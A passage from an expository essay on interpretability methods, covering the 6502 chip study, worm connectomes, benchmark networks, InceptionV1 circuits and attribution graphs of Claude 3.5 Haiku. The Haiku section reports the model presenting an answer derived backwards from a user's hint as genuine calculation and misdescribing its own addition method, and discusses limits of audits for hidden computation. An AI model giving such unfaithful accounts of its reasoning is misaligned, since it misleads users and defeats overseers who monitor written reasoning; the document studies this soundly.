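Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real version of the test on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate every one. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated the first ten seconds of each game starting up.

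They then disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing its input on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were needed for two games and 186 for only one, while the rest made no difference. No transistor in the chip is specific to a game. The 186 help with simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that one game needed while starting up and the others didn't. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results like those from a brain might wrongly conclude that some of the transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

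Jonas and Kording also tried other standard methods from neuroscience, with similar results:

| Analysis | Result | What was known about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness | The five they displayed had no direct connection with the pixel's brightness |
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several types, some with recognisable roles | There is only one physical type |
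| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differed by region, much like a brain's | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether past activity in one region helps predict another's | Some correct influences, but one missing in Pitfall | The missing influence, of the accumulator on the registers, exists |
| Rewrite all the activity as a sum of six components | Some components matched the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip computes |

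The last analysis is the closest to current work on language models. A sparse autoencoder also rewrites activity as a sum of components, and researchers then label each component by what it seems to track. The labels in the chip experiment were correct, but someone who knew only the labels couldn't have explained, as electrical engineering students learn to, how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, adds two stored numbers and saves the result.

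Kästner and Crook respond to comparisons with brains by saying that researchers have complete access to networks. But Jonas and Kording also had complete access to their simulated chip, which was deterministic and in which they could alter any transistor. Complete access therefore doesn't support the claim that more data and more precise interventions will produce understanding on their own.

However, access also allows better experiments than the ones Jonas and Kording ran. They thought that disabling transistors would have revealed much more if they had also controlled the code, for example by making the chip repeat a single operation. They added that they could have looked for adders if they had known that chips contain them. Interpretability researchers can easily control a network's input by writing thousands of prompts that differ in only one respect. To look for a particular component,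 they need a hypothesis about what the network contains.

The comparison between chips and networks is also imperfect. Games differ in the programs stored in memory, so one would not expect the processor to have a transistor for each game. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so it could well have a neuron that matters for only one subject. Jonas and Kording also acknowledged that they applied each method naively. A competent biologist who suspected that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong would have checked whether other programs needed it. Jonas and Kording's experiment is good evidence against describing a system without hypotheses or follow-up tests, but much weaker evidence against the natural-history approach as Darwin or Faraday practised it.

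### Forty years with a worm's wiring diagram

Biologists can test description on a real nervous system, that of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In the 1970s Sydney Brenner, who much later complained about data collected without theory, began a project to photograph slices of the worm through an electron microscope. In 1986 John White, Brenner and their colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the worm's 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections.

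The diagram was useful almost immediately. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes how Martin Chalfie, then in Brenner's laboratory, used it to explain why a worm backs away when touched on the head and moves forward when touched on the tail. He combined it with earlier findings to predict that one set of interneurons, which connect sensory neurons to motor neurons, drives forward movement and another drives backward movement. He confirmed this by killing those neurons with a laser.

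More complicated behaviour proved much harder to explain. In a public debate about whether to map larger brains, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon said of the worm's wiring diagram, "that connectome by itself has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, replied that her laboratory consulted the diagram for every experiment, as a source of hypotheses. These views are compatible, since Chalfie needed the diagram as well as a specific question and a laser.

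The nematode's wiring diagram leaves out much of what a simulation needs, including how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a 2025 essay by a researcher working on the problem, recounts more than 25 years of failed attempts to simulate the worm. In 2004 a Japanese group released a virtual worm that reacted to pokes on the head, but the group had used machine learning to choose missing values that would produce this reaction. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was starting his own project, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He left the project the next year, and the worm had still not been successfully simulated in 2025.

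In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the wiring diagram predicts neurons' responses to one another. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded, collecting data on 23,433 pairs of neurons. They compared these responses with those of a simulation based on the diagram. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to respond more, but the overall agreement was poor, scoring below zero on a scale where 1 is perfect. It remained poor even when they adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit their measurements.

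Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also communicate by releasing molecules that drift to other cells, which even careful tracing of the wires can't reveal. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three kinds of neurons would not react to it, but all three reacted strongly. The reactions weakened or disappeared in mutant worms that can't release these molecules normally.

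AI researchers can fairly reply that networks are more accessible than brains, since they know the strength and sign of every connection in a network and nothing drifts between its neurons. But this access only puts them where Jonas and Kording started, with a perfect simulation of something they still need to explain.

Konrad Körding, who co-wrote the chip study, now wants neuroscientists to collect much more data. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) argue that existing worm datasets are too small to support a model of the whole animal, and hard to combine because they come from different worms. They propose activating each neuron, recording its effect on all the others, and building a simulation from the results. They also criticise starting from hypotheses because, they say, almost every hypothesis is wrong when there are hundreds of brain regions and thousands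 of cell types, and testing them one by one rarely explains how a system works. They are arguing for systematic description of causes and effects, not just of wiring.

Worm models have improved, and *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* says that some now reproduce specific behaviours. But reproducing behaviour can be weak evidence that a model is correct, as Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and the researchers learned nothing about either animal from it. The trained network could make up for whatever was wrong with the rest of the model.

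Models of the fly's own nervous system have done better without such training. An earlier model of the fly brain took its connection weights from the wiring diagram and had its other parameters fixed in advance. It predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of its predictions. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) extended the approach to 172,433 neurons without changing those parameters. In that model, signals pass along a pathway if it supplies at least about 2% of its target's input. The failures came from an electrical connection and the nervous system's ongoing activity, which a wiring diagram doesn't include. A thorough description can therefore yield correct predictions without a general theory of brains, at least for some fairly direct behaviours.

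### Networks built from known programs

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that translates readable computer code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Because researchers know which program such a network runs, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it. They can also take a trained network, replace one part with a compiled program that does what they think the part does, and see whether the network still works. Jonas and Kording mention a similar standard for brains, by which scientists understand a region once they could replace it with a synthetic one.

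Compiled networks are not very realistic, because training would rarely produce such tidy weights. *InterpBench* (2024) partly addressed this with 86 small transformers trained to follow known circuits. The training rewarded a network when patching changed its output the way an equivalent change would alter the program's output, and discouraged parts outside the intended circuit from affecting the answer.

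ACDC finds circuits by removing connections that hardly affect the output. On the benchmark, it found the true circuits substantially better than Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts to switch off, and about as well as a method that estimates the effect of each connection from gradients. Researchers choosing a method for a language model could hardly make this comparison on the model itself, because its true circuits are unknown.

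Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. Each of the 86 networks is very small and does one thing, while a language model does many things at once. Their training also ensures that there is one intended circuit to find, unlike ordinary training. Other researchers test their methods on networks not built to contain a known program. Some train sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, while theorists at the Alignment Research Center study tiny trained models.

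### 45,702 explanations of one small network

In Méloux and colleagues' XOR experiment, which had no intended circuit, one small network had 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other. This total includes every interpretation of the 85 working sub-networks and the 159 placements of an algorithm.

A neuron can have several interpretations. In the textbook's XOR network, for example, the neuron $h_1$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", $h_1$ computes OR, which is true when at least one input is 1. If we count only 2 as "on", it computes AND. The AND interpretation fails in this network because $h_2$ also computes AND, so the network couldn't distinguish the inputs 0, 0 and 0, 1, which need different outputs. Méloux and colleagues used this kind of check to eliminate interpretations, one layer at a time. When a network has more neurons than the task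 needs, hundreds of interpretations per circuit can remain.

The experimenters tested each of the 85 circuits by deleting the rest of the network and running the circuit on its own. This shows that each circuit can compute XOR alone, but not that the whole network relies on it. The network might use only some of the circuits, or combine them.

But the test that produced the 159 placements does intervene on the complete network. The experimenters changed the activations that supposedly carried an algorithm's intermediate steps, and accepted a placement only if the network always responded as the algorithm would. They tried two of the 56 XOR formulas they could have written for a network of that depth, and both passed. Being able to intervene exactly and repeatedly didn't settle which explanation was right. When they trained many more networks on simple logical tasks, fewer than 2% had exactly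 one valid placement, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large models. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, so we can't infer much about language models from this result, but it shows that the problem isn't limited to two-input logic gates.

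Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either. A stricter test would require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states, and to give causal grounds for ignoring any part it leaves out. This would make better use of researchers' access to the network than the usual tests do, because it also covers the parts outside the proposed circuit.

Having several explanations can also be harmless. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the same motion in different terms, and physicists can prove when the two are equivalent. Interpretability researchers usually have no such proof for two circuits that pass the same tests in a language model. Without one, they can look for an input or intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, and test it.

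## Cataloguing the parts of a vision model

The best-known attempt to describe a trained network part by part is older than most of these tests. In March 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues, all then at OpenAI, began a series of articles called Circuits about InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier whose categories include about a hundred breeds of dog. Olah had been trying to explain InceptionV1's neurons from their weights since 2018, and the articles on its curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors had been published by the end of January 2021.

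### Small claims that can be wrong

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims, modelled on Schwann's three claims about cells: features are the fundamental units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks (universality). They called their claims speculative and knew that one of Schwann's had been badly wrong, but thought a strong statement worth making even if it turned out to be false. Many researchers at the time doubted that networks had meaningful features at all, and some believed that image models responded to little more than texture.

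Olah and colleagues argued that interpretability had no paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Researchers didn't agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge a result. Some wanted benchmarks to score each method, while others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed judging the work as natural science, by whether its statements about a network are true. True statements about a whole network are hard to make, so they studied small circuits, often with fewer than a dozen features. A claim about such a circuit is falsifiable because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

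They acknowledged that a statement about a dozen features covers very little of what a model does, but hoped that researchers would eventually break down statements about behaviour into statements about circuits. Alignment researchers need this to be possible because they are worried about a model's behaviour rather than how it detects curves.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

Curves were a deliberate choice of specimen. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, and many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or cars. Curve detectors fall in between, and artificial curves are easy to draw. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied a family of ten neurons in one of InceptionV1's early layers. Each responds most to curves of one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The project offered seven kinds of evidence that these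 neurons detect curves:

| Evidence | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Adjusted an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation | The image turned into curves |
| Dataset examples | Collected photographs that activate the neuron | The strongest activations came from curves in the expected orientation |
| Synthetic images | Drew curves of many orientations, curvatures and backgrounds | The neuron responded near one orientation, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners |
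| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs that activate one neuron | Its activation faded while that of the next neuron in the family rose |
| Implementation | Read the weights leading into the neuron | The weights amount to a procedure for detecting curves |
| Use | Read the weights leading out of it | Later neurons use it to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Handwritten circuit | Set weights by hand to detect curves | The artificial neurons behaved much like the natural ones |

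Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 379 show clocks, so a researcher who looked only at photographs might label it a clock detector. Feature visualization rules this out because it adds something to the image only if doing so raises the activation.

The photographs also gave the least clear result. Cammarata labelled more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. The labels matched strong activations well, but neuron 379 is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by how much it adds to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. To support this, they traced which earlier neurons had caused the activation and found faint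 curves in many images labelled as having none. Cammarata had by then looked at so many curves that afterimages made faint ones hard to judge. Correcting the labels this way comes close to using the hypothesis to fix the data that test it, although the tracing does provide separate evidence.

The drawn curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average. The neurons are also fragile, since barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is therefore a good description of what these neurons do, but a poor basis for predicting their exact response to a particular image.

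The evidence from weights is more unusual, because neuroscientists can rarely get anything like it. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same weights at every position in the image. Leaving out some details of the architecture, a neuron's weighted sum at position $p$ is

$$z(p) = b + \sum_i \sum_d w_i(d)\, a_i(p+d)$$

where $a_i(p+d)$ is the activation of earlier neuron $i$ at a distance and direction $d$ from $p$. For the curve detectors, $d$ runs over a grid of five by five positions. The weights from one earlier neuron to one later neuron are therefore 25 numbers that a researcher can display as a small picture.

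The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors. When plotted by position, the positive weights from a simple detector to a full detector of the same orientation form a curve. The full detector's activation rises when the simple detector is active at each point along that curve, as it would be if the image contained a curve there. Simple detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points, so they suppress the full detector. For a full detector of a different orientation, the pattern of weights is rotated to match.

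In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then used these ideas to build curve detectors by setting the weights by hand. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the natural ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. This is the best evidence of the seven, because a mistaken account of the procedure would probably have produced a circuit that didn't work. But the match is only approximate, and the natural neurons also have many smaller weights whose role the researchers didn't understand and which could support a rare second function.

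The researchers had expected to need a week for the curve family. They spent months on it and concluded that a complete investigation "would take a book". They didn't find this discouraging, because they had understood the basics at first glance, and looking at a visualization and a few photographs takes seconds, which is fast enough to survey a whole network. But a glance wouldn't reveal a rare second function, and a rare function may be the one that matters for alignment.

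### A detector nobody expected

Researchers could have guessed that a network would have curve detectors, since they already knew of them in animal brains, but nobody had expected the fifteen neurons that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes. Each responds when one side of an image patch has fine, dense detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low frequency). For example, a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background would activate one.

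All fifteen high-low frequency detectors are built the same way. The layer before them contains one group of neurons that responds to fine texture and another that responds to coarse texture, both largely regardless of orientation. Each detector has positive weights from the fine-texture group on one side and negative weights on the other, and the reverse for the coarse-texture group. The detectors differ only in how they arrange the two sides. In the next layer, eight of the twenty neurons most strongly connected to the family help detect boundaries, and these mostly respond the same way whichever side has the fine detail. This makes sense, since a camera often blurs the background behind an object.

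The Circuits researchers found this family because they were going through the early layers systematically. A researcher who began with a list of plausible features and searched for those would have missed it. It is probably the project's clearest case of researchers finding, through description, something that existing theory had not suggested.

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if artificial networks predicted a feature that biologists then found in brains, it would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature. Ding, Tran and colleagues reported cells that resemble these detectors in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, recorded the responses of thousands of neurons and trained a network to predict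 those responses. They then used the network to generate twenty images for each neuron, as different from one another as possible, that should all activate it strongly. The real neurons responded to these images at about 75% of the level of their best image, while the network had predicted 85%.

Many of these neurons required a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view but responded to almost any piece of a particular texture in the other. In about three quarters of the neurons the researchers analysed, the texture part responded best to higher frequencies than the fixed part did. When the researchers tested the model neurons on artificial scenes, 99% responded most to an image containing an object boundary, and for 39% the two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency.

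Ding and colleagues describe this as a close parallel to high-low frequency detectors. The parallel is only partial, because the mouse cells need a specific pattern on their low-frequency side, whereas InceptionV1's detectors respond to coarse texture in general. The study's method was designed to find whatever was there, and the comparison with InceptionV1 came afterwards, so the study did not test a prediction made in advance. It is better evidence for universality than a similar finding in another image classifier would have been, but it is not the successful prediction that Olah and colleagues had hoped for.

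### Motifs and a periodic table

In systems biology, a motif is a pattern of connections that recurs throughout a network of genes or nerve cells. Olah and colleagues saw such patterns in InceptionV1. One, equivariance, appears in the curve family, where rotated copies of a feature have rotated copies of the same weights, so one explanation covers all ten neurons. Another is "unioning over cases". Over three layers, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to either. The researchers were surprised that training had produced something this elaborate, when the network could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout regardless of direction.

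Olah and colleagues thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, because understanding one motif makes it easier to understand every circuit that contains it. They also imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could observe and catalogue across models. Both ideas depend on universality. If each network had its own motifs and features, learning the motifs of InceptionV1 would not help with the next model, and a table of its features would describe only InceptionV1. If universality was mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

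Chemists valued the periodic table partly because they could use its gaps to decide which elements to look for. The curve family is a modest equivalent. Its ten neurons left two large gaps in the range of orientations. *Curve Detectors* explained these in part by other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the family. Nobody had found these by examining neurons individually, even after months of work on the family.

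### How far networks converge

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four vision networks, and some similar features in networks trained on photographs of places rather than objects. They thought a proper test would have to establish that the features were the same, not merely correlated, and then find the same weights between them in each model. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* partly met this standard. It reported this family of detectors in four architectures, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, and separated the incoming weights in several networks into the same fine-texture and coarse-texture components.

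Most of the later debate has been about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a broader claim that Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even when one model processes images and the other text. To test this, researchers give photographs to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then measure how similarly the two sets of activations are arranged.

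In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that model size alone can raise many measurements of similarity between models' representations. Some scores rise by chance when a representation has many dimensions compared with the number of samples. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so larger models have more chances to get a high score by chance.

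Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, and recalculating the best score many times. They took as a threshold, $c$, the score that only about 5% of shuffled results exceed, and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.40 falls to about 0.14 if the threshold is 0.30, but only to 0.39 if the threshold is 0.02.

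Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure of overall similarity correlated with the language models' capability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. A different kind of measure counts how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours are also neighbours among the captions. Its correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models come to agree on which things are close together, but not on the overall arrangement or even on the distances between neighbours.

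You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on them. They built a global measure that also ignores distances. It links all the samples into a tree with the smallest total length and counts how many links two models share. By this measure, more capable models did converge globally. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the convergence weakened at both scales. But their stricter settings are very demanding. At the middle one, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to less than a ten-thousandth, so it isn't surprising that few links passed.

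Whether two models are converging thus depends on what a researcher measures, and none of these measures compares individual features or circuits. Rotating a model's activations would change what each neuron responds to but leave the distances between activations, and therefore their nearest neighbours, unchanged. Two models can also arrive at similar representations by different computations. The results make it more plausible that a feature found in one capable model will have a counterpart in another, but they don't replace the comparison of weights that Olah and colleagues asked for in 2020, which a periodic table of features would need for every entry.

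### The neurons that stalled the catalogue

The Circuits project produced more concepts than laws. Researchers still work with features, circuits and polysemantic neurons, and can apply most of the seven kinds of evidence to any neuron they want to check. Motifs are recurring arrangements, but the project offers no way to predict when training will produce one. The consistent depth of the high-low frequency detectors is like one of Kepler's regularities, a measured pattern that nobody derived from a theory.

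Neurons in the later layers were harder to catalogue. Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. One well-known later-layer neuron responds to both cats and cars. Feature visualization produced cat faces, car fronts and cat legs separately, with no subtle property in common. Such neurons make circuits very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships. The project attributed the problem to superposition, and the neuron-by-neuron catalogue stalled.

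In 2026 Cammarata rejected that explanation for InceptionV1, arguing instead that flaws in the architecture overloaded the later layers and that weak visualization tools made them look worse than they were. With ordinary improvements that designers have since adopted, and the same model size and training data, Cammarata finds 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. If this is right, researchers drew the wrong conclusion from InceptionV1, much as Schleiden did from palm seeds, and comparing the late layers of several architectures in 2020 might have exposed the problem years earlier.

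Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis about what neurons respond to, more than about how they work together. Even if every neuron had a reliable label, researchers would have to explain the connections between them. The ten curve detectors alone took months to study.

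## Case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, five years after the Circuits series began, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, including Chris Olah, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The paper presents case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic had released the previous October. The team compared their method to a microscope and wanted to make as few assumptions as possible about what they would see. The Circuits researchers had asked what a neuron does across all images, but Lindsey and colleagues took one prompt at a time and asked what steps led from it to the model's next word.

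### How to trace one answer

A language model produces one token at a time. In each layer, attention heads first move information between tokens, and then a block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. Many MLP neurons look polysemantic, so the researchers trained a substitute for them that is easier to interpret.

The substitute is a kind of transcoder, a second network trained to imitate an MLP's output using a few active features from a large set. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had used transcoders to find circuits in 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ stands for the activations of the features that read from layer $k$, the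 imitation of the MLP's output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

where each $W$ is a table of learned weights. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so a good deal of what the MLPs do is missing from it.

These errors build up when the transcoder replaces every MLP at once. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the version with replacements chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. The researchers therefore correct the substitute separately for each prompt, adding an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's and copying the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected version gives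 exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

Once the attention patterns are fixed, the influence of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is simply

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the earlier feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences, running from the tokens of the prompt through the features and error terms to the output.

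Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes the parts that have little influence on the output, typically cutting the number of features and other nodes to a tenth while losing about a fifth of the explanation. The researchers then label the remaining features, mostly by reading passages that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. In one graph, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated them as one because the model was completing an acronym and only the word's first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this grouping but found no method that handled every case.

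The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in Haiku itself and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which is good practice. But they usually tried the intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the test easier to pass.

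Training the transcoder takes a lot of compute, but when the method works, a practised researcher can see the main mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two, although testing takes longer. The earlier work on curve detectors took months.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by having memorised that "Austin" tends to follow words like these.

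Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to "Austin" in the graph. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital groups together promoted "Austin". In the second, the Dallas features connected directly to the Austin features, skipping Texas.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features that promote capitals largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital features instead led the model to complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

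These results show that both groups matter, but they don't show that the Texas features determine which state the next step uses. To test that, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced. When they inserted features for places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to activate them more strongly, perhaps because such features fit the circuit less naturally.

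The swap meets the standard that Hu and colleagues set for claims about mechanisms, because it starts from a proposed operation, looking up a given state's capital, which predicts a particular new answer. It is good evidence that Haiku can take the two-step route on this prompt. It doesn't show how much that route and the shortcut each contribute to the usual answer, or how the model stores the capitals.

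### Choosing the rhyme first

In the second case, Haiku was given a line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph linked "rabbit" to features that were active on the line break, before the second line had begun. Features on the word "it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find improvisation. Since the model writes one token at a time, it could have improvised most of the line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

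If these features are a plan, changing them should change the ending. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model rewrote the line to end in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, "green" became a likely ending although it doesn't rhyme. The same intervention on any other token didn't affect the last word.

A plan should also shape the words before the rhyme. In the graph for the word "like", the rabbit features promoted features that are active before comparisons. Suppressing the rabbit features changed the wording of the line to suit the new ending. In another poem, which began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was inserted.

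The researchers inserted "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. A random sample is much better evidence than a single couplet, but this experiment only shows how often Haiku follows an inserted plan. It is less clear how often Haiku makes its own plans, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, they couldn't tell whether the transcoder had no feature for the planned word or the model had no plan.

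### Familiar names, and answers worked out backwards

Language models sometimes hallucinate, or make up facts. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it has no record of such a person. The graph for this reply contains a group of "can't answer" features that become active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining to answer seems to be the default. For a question about Michael Jordan, features that represent well-known people and known answers suppress this group. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the suppressing features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport.

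The same mechanism may explain some natural hallucinations. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It had apparently recognised the name and treated that as a sign that it knew a paper. But activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and other effects required activations much stronger than natural ones. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

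Another case is more directly relevant to alignment, because developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning. The researchers asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly, and the graph showed it dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the result of a calculation. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. With an easier problem, involving the square root of 0.64, the model got the right result whatever the user suggested. The graph therefore revealed a step that was missing from the written reasoning, although the researchers had chosen these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find.

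Haiku's explanation of how it adds is also wrong. For 36 + 59, one path in the graph estimated a sum near 92 while another computed the last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked for its method, the model gave the school method of carrying the one. The feature that combines a 6 and a 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of academic journals, where the model had to add a volume number to a founding year. Replacing it with a feature for two 9s changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is some of the study's best evidence that a mechanism found on one prompt also works on very different ones.

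### Three prompts in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt.

Attention causes many of the failures. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku correctly answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features that mark option B as correct, but it doesn't show how the model identified the correct option, because that depends on where the attention heads attend, which the method takes as given. In other cases the error terms hide the computation. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues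 could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although hallucination can depend on a feature that something else has switched off.

Even when a graph is readable, its steps may be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graphs with the measured effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions became much worse many layers after an intervention. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small logical network whose true circuit is known, that the transcoder can replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same outputs. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this. Since this error removes steps, it casts more doubt on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin than on the step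 through Texas, which the swap confirmed in Haiku itself.

One convincing couplet is enough to show that Haiku can plan a rhyme, even if researchers publish only their successes. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs of this kind, and also call them a biased sample. The bias matters when someone uses the cases to decide what is typical. Suppose researchers try 100 prompts, can read 25 of the graphs, and find tidy intermediate steps in all 25. The true share of prompts with such steps could be anything from 25% to 100%. The unreadable graphs probably differ from the others, because the method fails most often where the important computation happens in attention or where the transcoder lacks the right features. A collection of only the readable cases will therefore make models look more orderly than they are.

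Selection also limits what a safety check can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding some dangerous computation, and the method would reveal it a quarter of the time, with no false alarms. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9} \approx 7.7\%$$

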